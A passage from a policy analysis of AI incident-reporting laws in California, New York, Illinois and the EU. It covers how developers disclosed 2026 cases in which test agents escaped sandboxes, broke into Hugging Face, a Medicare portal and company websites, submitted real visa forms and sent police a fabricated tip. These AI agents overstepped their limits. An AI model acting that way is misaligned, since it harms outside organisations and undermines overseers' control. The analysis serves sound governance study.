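The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual, anonymised summary for the legislature and the governor. If developers judged that nothing in 2026 met the definition, the first summary could be almost empty, even though several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

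A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine if they don't. A carmaker that breaks the federal crash-reporting order faces a maximum penalty of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

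California deliberately chose a narrow law. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". The law also requires a state department to recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

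New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), five days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, so the breach cannot explain the signing.

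| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **If life is in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the article |
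| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |

In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It will publish annual reports on AI safety starting in 2028, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's. California's law has a similar provision, so companies might send one report instead of several if Congress passed a federal law. When Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

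The sponsor's statement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, is the source for the recipients in Illinois. Illinois follows California's definitions and thresholds closely but adds a mandatory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will be annual, and the law sets rules for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Auditors could find failures that never met the reporting threshold, so the audit partly substitutes for a wider definition.

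The shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face breach even if it had been reportable. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20 and told the public on July 21. A 72-hour rule would have given it until July 23, and California's rule until August 4. All three state deadlines depend on the company knowing about an incident, so they give developers no reason to look harder for failures.

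The European law sets a lower bar in some respects, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the harms that make an incident "serious": death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in 2025 and OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds deadlines, such as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. For breaking the Act itself, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which for a large developer is far more than any of the state penalties.

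### Three failures under the four laws

Three failures show where the reporting thresholds lie. In the first, a coding agent deletes a small company's customer database, as happened to PocketOS. The second is the Hugging Face breach. In the third, which is hypothetical, an agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a power company's systems and cuts off electricity to a region for several hours. The table lists the power cut twice because the result depends on whether it hurts anyone.

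| Event | California | New York and Illinois (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted customer database | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Hugging Face breach | No report, according to state officials | Probably no report | Disputed, though OpenAI did report it |
| Power cut, nobody hurt, damage below $1 billion | No report unless the agent deceived its developer as the law describes | Probably the same as California | Uncertain |
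| Power cut that causes a death | Report | Report | Report |

The database case meets none of the tests in the state laws, since nobody was hurt and the affected company, which makes car rental software, lost far less than $1 billion. The duty to report would also fall on the model's developer, which may not know what its customer's agent did. In Europe, losing a database could arguably count as serious harm to property, but that is hard to defend if the owner recovers the data.

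In September 2026, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The text of the law supports their conclusion. The agents committed what would be a serious cyberattack, but it injured nobody and the known losses were small. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the American states' definition.

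The power cut is the most surprising result. Few people would consider a regional blackout caused by an AI agent minor, yet the developer could plausibly argue in all three states that it had nothing to report. The European Act mentions critical infrastructure, but Article 3 requires the disruption to be "serious and irreversible", and engineers who restored the supply by evening would have reversed it. A regulator might read the phrase more broadly, for example by treating lost working hours as irreversible, but a company's lawyers would contest that.

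Other laws would fill part of the gap. American grid operators already report major outages to the Department of Energy, although they might not know that an AI agent was responsible. In 2022, Congress ordered a broader federal rule on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. The rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

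Existing reporting duties cover the other two failures even less. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require notice when certain personal data is exposed. A deletion does not expose data, and a company that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

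So the state laws come close to requiring reports only after a disaster. They would still be useful after a first death, when investigators would want a report within days and the victim's family might not know that an AI agent was involved. But they will not produce counts of smaller failures and near misses, which a government could use to recognize a problem earlier. If everyday mishaps became much rarer, the official figures would hardly change, because they never included those mishaps.

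### How far the EU has gone

Accounts of the EU's response to the breaches differ. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeated this three days later. At the end of November, however, Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

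The Commission describes something more limited. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. As of December 6, the Commission was preparing a formal investigation but had not opened one, so the earlier reports were probably using "investigation" in its everyday sense.

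Opening proceedings would not settle whether the Act covers these failures. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it does not bind a court, and the Act's list of harms doesn't mention such breaches. The Act also exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission could get around this exemption by treating the escapes as failures of the risk assessment that the companies were required to do during internal research. The timing could also be disputed, since the Commission gained its power to fine AI developers on August 2, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

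Even so, the European case counts against the claim that governments need a catastrophe to act. An agency with existing powers started asking questions about breaches that hurt nobody, much as NHTSA did with driverless cars. OpenAI also told the AI Office about a breach that it may not have been legally required to report. Companies may report more under a vague threshold backed by a large fine than under a precise one that they can show they have not reached.

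### A wider definition without legal force

In October 2026, three American agencies published a definition that does not depend on harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (NIST is the federal standards institute, the NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

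NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach its operator's rules or safeguards, including implied ones. Those rules or safeguards must be meant to keep the agent on task or under human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the actions, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

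A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an agent tried to delete a live database against instructions and a confirmation step stopped it, the company should probably record a near miss.

This definition covers many everyday mishaps. The Replit agent that deleted a database during a code freeze broke an explicit rule, and the document lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. Buying a $31 box of eggs is unlikely to count as "significant", but thousands of such purchases by an agent might. But the document is aimed mainly at companies that train or test advanced agents, and it says only that the practices "may also apply" to those that deploy them.

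The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that companies should keep evidence of the incident, a reconstruction of what the agents did, logs that nobody can alter undetected, an analysis of the root cause and a report on the lessons. Companies should also strengthen their controls before restarting an agent. They can share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The last two practices are to notify the government and to inform the public.

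Much of this would be valuable if companies did it, but nothing obliges them to. The agencies also left severity scores for later work, so each company decides which failures are serious enough to report. Hoefer also reports that a White House task force said developers "must" disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires such disclosure.

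The agencies had started work before the summer's breaches. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents on May 14, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). As with the bills in Congress, the breach seems to have drawn attention to a subject specialists were already working on.

### GovAI's proposed repairs

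GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote and the think tank published on September 18, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators. Existing reporting laws revealed none of them. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
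3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

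The first recommendation would do the most to change which failures the state laws cover. California's law already covers some failures inside a company, since its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law did not cover the Hugging Face breach because the breach caused too little harm. A duty to report near misses could have covered the earlier signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

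Independent investigation and data preservation matter more after a report arrives. OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood Research could examine. An investigator with legal powers could have looked at May and June as well. Better identification of AI agents would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

The safe harbour is the hardest part to design. Aviation's version protects individual pilots and controllers, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect companies with large legal departments. If it were too generous, a company that had ignored earlier warnings could avoid the consequences by reporting the resulting failure. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot scheme is sensible for that reason.

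### Counting small failures together

GovAI's list does not include a rule for adding up small incidents, which reporting laws would need in order to capture everyday mishaps. Suppose a faulty update makes a popular coding agent delete data at 400 companies, and each loses $50,000, for a total of $20 million. Under California's definition, the same fault would have to hit more than 20,000 companies to pass $1 billion, and the developer could still argue that each company's loss was a separate incident.

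Regulators in other fields have written rules for counting related incidents together. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, defines a cybersecurity incident to include a series of related unauthorised occurrences, so a listed company cannot avoid disclosure by treating each intrusion separately. Under the EU's more specific rules on digital resilience in finance, a bank must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident.

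The approach suits AI agents because thousands of them may run on one model and share its faults. Under a similar rule with a $10 million trigger, the developer in the example would have to report after about 200 of the 400 deletions.

Deciding what counts as the same cause would be difficult. In the PocketOS case, the model's developer could blame the hosting company's lack of safeguards, and the host could blame the agent. Each company would also see only part of the pattern. PocketOS, for example, had no way of knowing how many other businesses had lost a database that month.

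An agency could instead look for connections between incidents. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026 partly to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). AI incident forms could likewise have fields for the model, its version, the tool it was using and the safeguard that failed. This works only if someone reports the small incidents.

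With a time limit, older harm also stops counting toward the trigger, just as the public forgets it. In the earlier threshold model, frequent mishaps did 0.5 units of harm a month and rare ones did 0.05. Over six months, that is 3 units and 0.3 units. A trigger of 2 units would catch the frequent mishaps but never the rare ones, even if they continued for years. Legislators who expect mishaps to become rarer would need a longer window or a lower trigger to catch them.

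### The case for a high threshold

One good reason not to make companies report everything is that the number of reports could be very large. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. A thousand in three months would be about 11 a day, not counting near misses or anything that ordinary users noticed.

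An agency with enough staff could handle that volume, since NASA receives almost 300 aviation reports a day. But NASA has experienced analysts and half a century of practice, while a state emergency office may have a few people who have never read an agent's logs. Even a large collection of data may not lead anyone to act, as happened with the records of close calls near Reagan National.

Penalties can increase the number of unnecessary reports. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance that the attorney general would consider an event reportable, and the fine is $1 million, the expected cost of not reporting it is $10,000, so filing a report for $2,000 is cheaper. Vague definitions encourage this defensive reporting, which makes serious cases harder to find.

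Reporting also takes up the time of the people who understand the failure, often while they are still trying to stop it. Large developers can hire staff for this, but a small company that builds agents on someone else's model may have only a few engineers. California's legislature cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason to limit SB 53 to the most advanced developers. NHTSA made a similar argument when it relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025.

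Detailed reports also pose a security risk. A good account of how an agent escaped shows attackers the weakness it exploited, and a government database of such accounts would be an attractive target. SB 53 keeps the reports secret to protect them, but this prevents outside researchers from learning from them, so even a well-reported failure may do nothing to inform public debate. Candid reports can also help someone who sues the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them short.

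These objections are strongest against a single low threshold with a short deadline. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public purposes, and the purposes here require different information. Emergency services need to hear about a danger to life within hours, but they don't need reports of wrong purchases. Someone studying trends needs the number of wrong purchases, but can wait three months for it and doesn't need the victims' names.

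NHTSA's order already works this way, with a five-day deadline for serious crashes and a monthly one for minor crashes. A law on AI agents could keep the 24-hour rule for threats to life, give companies a few days to report an agent that enters someone else's systems, and require a quarterly count of smaller failures along with the number of tasks completed. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, so legislators could add the count to that summary. The count would take far less work than a thousand separate reports and would give researchers the failure rate that incident databases lack, although it would still leave out failures that users did not notice or mention to the company.

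## What companies chose to disclose in 2026, and why rarity can favour silence

Because the reporting laws cover so few failures, AI companies largely decided for themselves what to tell the public in 2026. Four cases from that year show how much their choices differed. In each, an AI agent acted on another organisation's website without permission while its developer was training or testing it. The known harm was small, well below the level at which the American state laws require a company to report.

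### Who revealed what, and when

| Case | Event | Company learned of it | Told those affected | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Date unclear | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |
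| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Date unclear | Date unclear | October 9 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 | Anthropic |

The Medicare case began when an OpenAI agent could not find figures on government spending on skin medicines. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent got into the non-public part of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent ran commands and copied internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

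Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past runs that it started after the Hugging Face breach. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced the breach at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

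OpenAI was responsible for only part of the silence. Of the 96 days between the breach and the announcement, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and another 13 before the government told the public. Government staff worried that OpenAI would publish before the government was ready.

The 29-day delay may have been the most dangerous part, because other attackers could have used the flaw the agent had found, and Services Australia didn't know it needed fixing. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Despite the delay, OpenAI's email was inaccurate. It said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

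Google's case came from a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the test environment had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time.

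Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google had not disclosed them because it did not consider them "misalignment" (a model acting against its developer's intentions), according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Google called the break-ins a case of "mistaken identity".

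Researchers need to know whether a model ignored its instructions or misunderstood them, but the distinction matters much less to a company whose password an agent has guessed. Irregular also said that the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models, which means Google kept quiet about a kind of failure that its competitors had already disclosed.

Anthropic published both of its cases itself. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model sent one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, and nobody had processed any of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

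In the other case, Anthropic had asked its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form, and the model used the form to report a sighting it had made up. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

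Here too, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip and roughly two more to tell the police and publish. Better incentives to disclose would not have shortened those ten weeks.

### When rarity makes silence more convincing

If outsiders knew that a company had news and could prove it, they would assume the worst when it said nothing, because a company with good news would publish it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the economist Ronald Dye explained that companies can still keep quiet about bad news because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Jung and Kwon extended Dye's model in 1988 and found that managers disclose more bad news when investors think managers are more likely to have news.

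A simple illustration with invented numbers applies this reasoning to AI agents. Let q be the chance, in outsiders' eyes, that a company has had a serious incident in the past year. Let L be the company's loss if people know about an incident, including lost customers and legal costs. If no company ever discloses, outsiders learn nothing from silence and treat every company as having had an incident with probability q. For a company that has had one:

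- Disclosing costs L.
- Staying silent costs qL.
- Silence therefore saves L − qL = (1 − q)L.

If outsiders think an incident is as likely as not (q = 0.5), the company avoids half of L by staying silent. If they think incidents are rare (q = 0.05), it avoids 95% of L. The incident is the same in both cases, but hardly anyone suspects it in the second.

Silence also carries a risk. Suppose there is a chance d that someone else reveals the incident, and that a company caught hiding it loses L plus an extra penalty P for the concealment. If nothing comes out, outsiders become slightly less suspicious, and their estimate falls from q to r:

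- r = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The top of the fraction is the chance that an incident happened and stayed hidden, and the bottom is the chance that nothing came out, whether or not there was an incident. Disclosure pays if it costs less than silence does on average:

- L < d(L + P) + (1 − d)rL
- which rearranges to P > [(1 − d)/d] × (1 − r)L

| Believed chance of an incident (q) | Chance of discovery (d) | Belief if nothing comes out (r) | Penalty needed for disclosure to pay |
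|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.41 | 1.37L |
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.036 | 2.25L |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.48L |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.021 | 0.65L |

With a 30% chance of discovery, making incidents seem ten times rarer raises the necessary penalty by about two-thirds. When incidents seem rare, doubling the chance of discovery cuts the necessary penalty by about 70%, so detection matters more than rarity in this example. The effect of rarity is also limited, because the necessary penalty would be only 2.33L even if outsiders thought incidents almost impossible.

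Everyday mishaps remind people that agents fail. If these mishaps disappeared, outsiders could lower q for serious incidents too, even if agents in companies' internal tests were as dangerous as before. A company with something to hide would then benefit from the good reputation of its ordinary products.

The illustration assumes that no company discloses. If outsiders expected every company to disclose, they would take silence as proof of a clean record, and r would be zero. The penalty needed would then be 2.33L at a 30% chance of discovery, whatever q is. Concealment is therefore more tempting when other companies usually disclose, because outsiders are more likely to trust a company's silence.

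*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) models an expert who chooses between a risky project and a safe one. Each result that stays on record changes how competent the public thinks the expert is. Scientific journals, for example, can make failures more visible by agreeing to publish a study before anyone knows the result. Under the model's simplest assumptions, making failures more visible weakens the caution that a high reputation can otherwise encourage.

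Lukyanov's model concerns which projects experts choose, not whether they admit failures, so it doesn't directly apply to AI companies' disclosures. But it raises the possibility that a well-regarded company might run riskier tests if people came to treat published failures as a normal part of research. Riskier tests are often welcome in science, but they would be less welcome on the open internet, where other people would bear some of the harm.

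### What happened to firms that hid cyberattacks

Research on cyberattacks gives some idea of the penalty for concealment. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Disclosed attacks were associated with a fall of about 0.7% in share value, and withheld attacks with a fall of about 3.6% in the month of discovery.

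They also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. This fits the illustration, since a company gains little by staying silent once people are suspicious. If the same were true of AI companies, a long period without visible failures would make voluntary disclosure less likely.

If the share prices are taken at face value, concealment looks like a bad choice. If L is 0.7% of a company's value, the extra loss of 2.9 percentage points for a hidden attack makes P about 4.1 times L. With q at 0.05, a company would do better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above about 19%.

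However, managers probably hide the worst attacks, and Amir, Levi and Livne's evidence is consistent with that. Suppose the hidden attacks were three times as damaging as the disclosed ones. L would then be 2.1% and P 1.5%, and disclosure would pay only if the chance of discovery was above about 58%. The share-price figures alone can't show which case is closer to the truth, and they leave out every attack that stayed hidden.

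Share prices would be an even weaker guide to agent failures. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, and a break-in at three small websites would barely affect the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. For AI developers, more of L and P may come from new regulation, lost government contracts and staff resignations.

### Whether one disclosure led to the next

In the illustration, when one company discloses a failure, others with similar methods gain less from staying silent, because outsiders become more suspicious of all of them. If q rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the benefit of silence falls from 95% of L to 50%. L may also fall, because the second company to admit a failure is less newsworthy than the first.

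Events after July 2026 partly fit this prediction. After OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to companies' systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Anthropic published the cases before August 10. By mid-September, the public also knew of a similar incident with a Meta model.

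Google is the main counterexample. It knew about its incidents by late July, and its competitors' admissions should have made its own less damaging, but it said nothing for almost two months. One explanation is that once the others had disclosed, people took Google's silence to mean that it had nothing to report. That would fit the version of the illustration in which outsiders expect disclosure. Google's own explanation, which could also be true, is that the incidents were not the kind it thought worth publishing.

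The run of disclosures has several other possible causes, and some explain it at least as well as cheaper disclosure does:

- **Companies were searching.** A company can't disclose an incident it has not found. OpenAI began its review because of the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may have increased the number of known incidents without making OpenAI any more willing to publish them.
- **More people knew.** Irregular had worked with several developers and told them about the problem at about the same time. Each company had reason to think that a tester, a competitor or a journalist might reveal its incident.
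- **Politicians were asking.** A follow-up letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, repeats a question from August 10 about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23. The White House was also working on a voluntary framework for advanced AI.
- **Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.** It filed for a public offering in October, and a company in that position has good reason not to leave a known incident for investors to discover later.

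In the illustration, wider knowledge and closer scrutiny both raise d, and raising d lowers the required penalty more than raising q does. The order of disclosures therefore fits the idea that companies disclose incidents when silence becomes risky. It is much weaker evidence that one company's candour made its competitors more candid. To test that, researchers would need to know when each company found each incident, including those it never published.

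### Whether candour pays

Disclosing might earn a company enough trust to make silence a mistake even when nobody suspects anything. Suppose that trust is worth 30% of L. With q at 0.05 and a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to make disclosure the better choice would fall from 2.25L to 1.25L.

The 2026 cases give mixed evidence on whether companies receive such credit. When OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

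OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and for the company's response, and Albanese then called OpenAI constructive and open. He did so only after making the breach public and criticising the company, so his praise shows that an apology can help, but not that disclosing the breach voluntarily would have helped. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, still had to answer questions before Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

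Anthropic disclosed its cases voluntarily and still faced criticism. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Philadelphia police as responding that "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The criticism was fair, since the company had taken more than two months to notice the tip. But other companies could conclude that disclosing even a failed tip, which the police had already dismissed as spam, leads mainly to bad publicity.

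Frequent disclosure could also make people indifferent. If companies reported an escape every week, each report would probably harm its company less, so disclosure would be easier, but the reports would also put less pressure on legislators. If incidents became rare, each report might be more striking and more damaging to the company. If L rose by half as q fell to 0.05, the penalty needed would be about 3.4 times the original L, compared with 1.37 times when incidents seemed common.

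A company whose agents rarely fail can limit this effect by publishing how often they work. Waymo can set each crash against hundreds of millions of driverless miles. An AI developer that regularly published how many tasks its agents completed, along with their failures, could make the same argument and would have less to fear from a single bad incident. Rare failures would then give the company a reason to disclose them, because the full record would help its case. This works only if people believe the figures, which is difficult when the company is their only source.

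### Safe harbours and liability

In the illustration, with q at 0.05 and a 30% chance of discovery, a safe harbour that halved the cost of disclosure would reduce the penalty needed from 2.25L to about 0.58L. Doubling the chance of discovery would reduce it by about as much.

Halving L would be difficult in practice, though. A government can waive its own fines and limit some lawsuits, but it can't make customers return or stop newspapers from covering the story. In the same example, if a known incident would cost a developer $100 million, the penalty for hiding it would have to be about $225 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice. Waiving California's maximum fine of $1 million would give that developer little reason to disclose.

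Lawsuits are a more serious obstacle to candour. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a full account of what the company knew and when, so the company's lawyers have a reason to delay a report until the investigation is over. The report in the Medicare case was delayed in this way, though not necessarily for that reason.

This fear may currently exceed the actual risk. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other organisations' computers, because the main American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. Other laws apply when personal data is exposed, but most of the reported break-ins exposed none.

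Stricter liability, such as Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed for hacking by AI agents, would give companies a stronger reason to prevent break-ins, but it could also give them a stronger reason to hide those that happen. If a new law doubled L for both disclosed and hidden incidents, the penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile would double too. Legislators could avoid this by making companies pay much more for hidden incidents than for reported ones, and by improving the chances of detection.

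A law on AI incidents could adapt aviation's compromise by keeping a company's report out of court while leaving its logs and its staff's testimony available to anyone who sues. The company should get this protection only if it also tells the victims quickly. Otherwise it could report to a regulator in confidence, gain the protection, and leave an agency like Services Australia with an unfixed flaw.

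Such a law could still discourage companies from looking for failures, since a company that never reviews its agents' logs has no known failures to conceal. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs from its tests. A duty to monitor agents and keep the logs would make it harder for companies to defend themselves by saying they didn't know.

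### Confidential reports

Confidential reporting avoids some of the publicity that discourages disclosure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure for severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for others. NIST would run the database, modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents. The paper also recommends that governments clarify who is liable for what, so that companies know what they risk by reporting.

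Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. A company that wanted its claim paid would have to explain its failure to at least one outsider. Several of the contributors work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market for such policies. The suggestion also wouldn't help with failures that don't lead to a claim, such as a false tip to the police.

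Competition is another reason to report in private. An agent that escapes from a test is dangerous, but it is also evidence that its developer has built something capable. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a competitor may take it as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. Companies that are further ahead have more to lose if rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

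Rewards for disclosure could therefore lead competitors to speed up more often. In one numerical example that satisfies Ding's equations, the more advanced companies publish 10% of the dangers they find, the less advanced ones publish 15%, and the competitor speeds up after 25% of the warnings. Doubling what a company gains from reporting doubles all three figures, to 20%, 30% and 50%. The public gets twice as many warnings, but the competitor speeds up four times as often.

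Ding also finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if the company publishes them only to avoid a shared accident. Adding a confidential channel can make the competitor less likely to speed up after each public warning. These results are theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release plans.

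AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. Thousands of flights a day resemble one another, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so if a report said that an agent had entered a national health portal, readers would soon identify the developer. The body receiving such reports might have to publish only counts and general lessons. The counts would still track failures after the public had stopped noticing them, but journalists and legislators would have few stories to react to.

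### Making failures harder to hide

Independent detection is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on the company's goodwill, but there was little independent detection in the 2026 cases. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, almost three months late, and the Philadelphia police had treated the false tip as ordinary spam. The latter two might never have known that an AI agent was involved if the developer had not said so.

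One improvement, which GovAI also recommends, would be to give websites a reliable way to tell which developer's agent is using them. A police department that received an odd tip could then ask the developer about it the same day. This would work best for accidents, because someone who wanted to misuse an agent could try to remove the identification.

Outside testers are another possible source of information. Irregular says it had told every relevant developer about the break-ins by late July. If the law had required testers to inform a regulator as well, officials would have learned of Google's case more than a month before the Wall Street Journal reported it. Developers might respond to such a law by hiring fewer outside testers, so legislators would also have to make independent testing compulsory.
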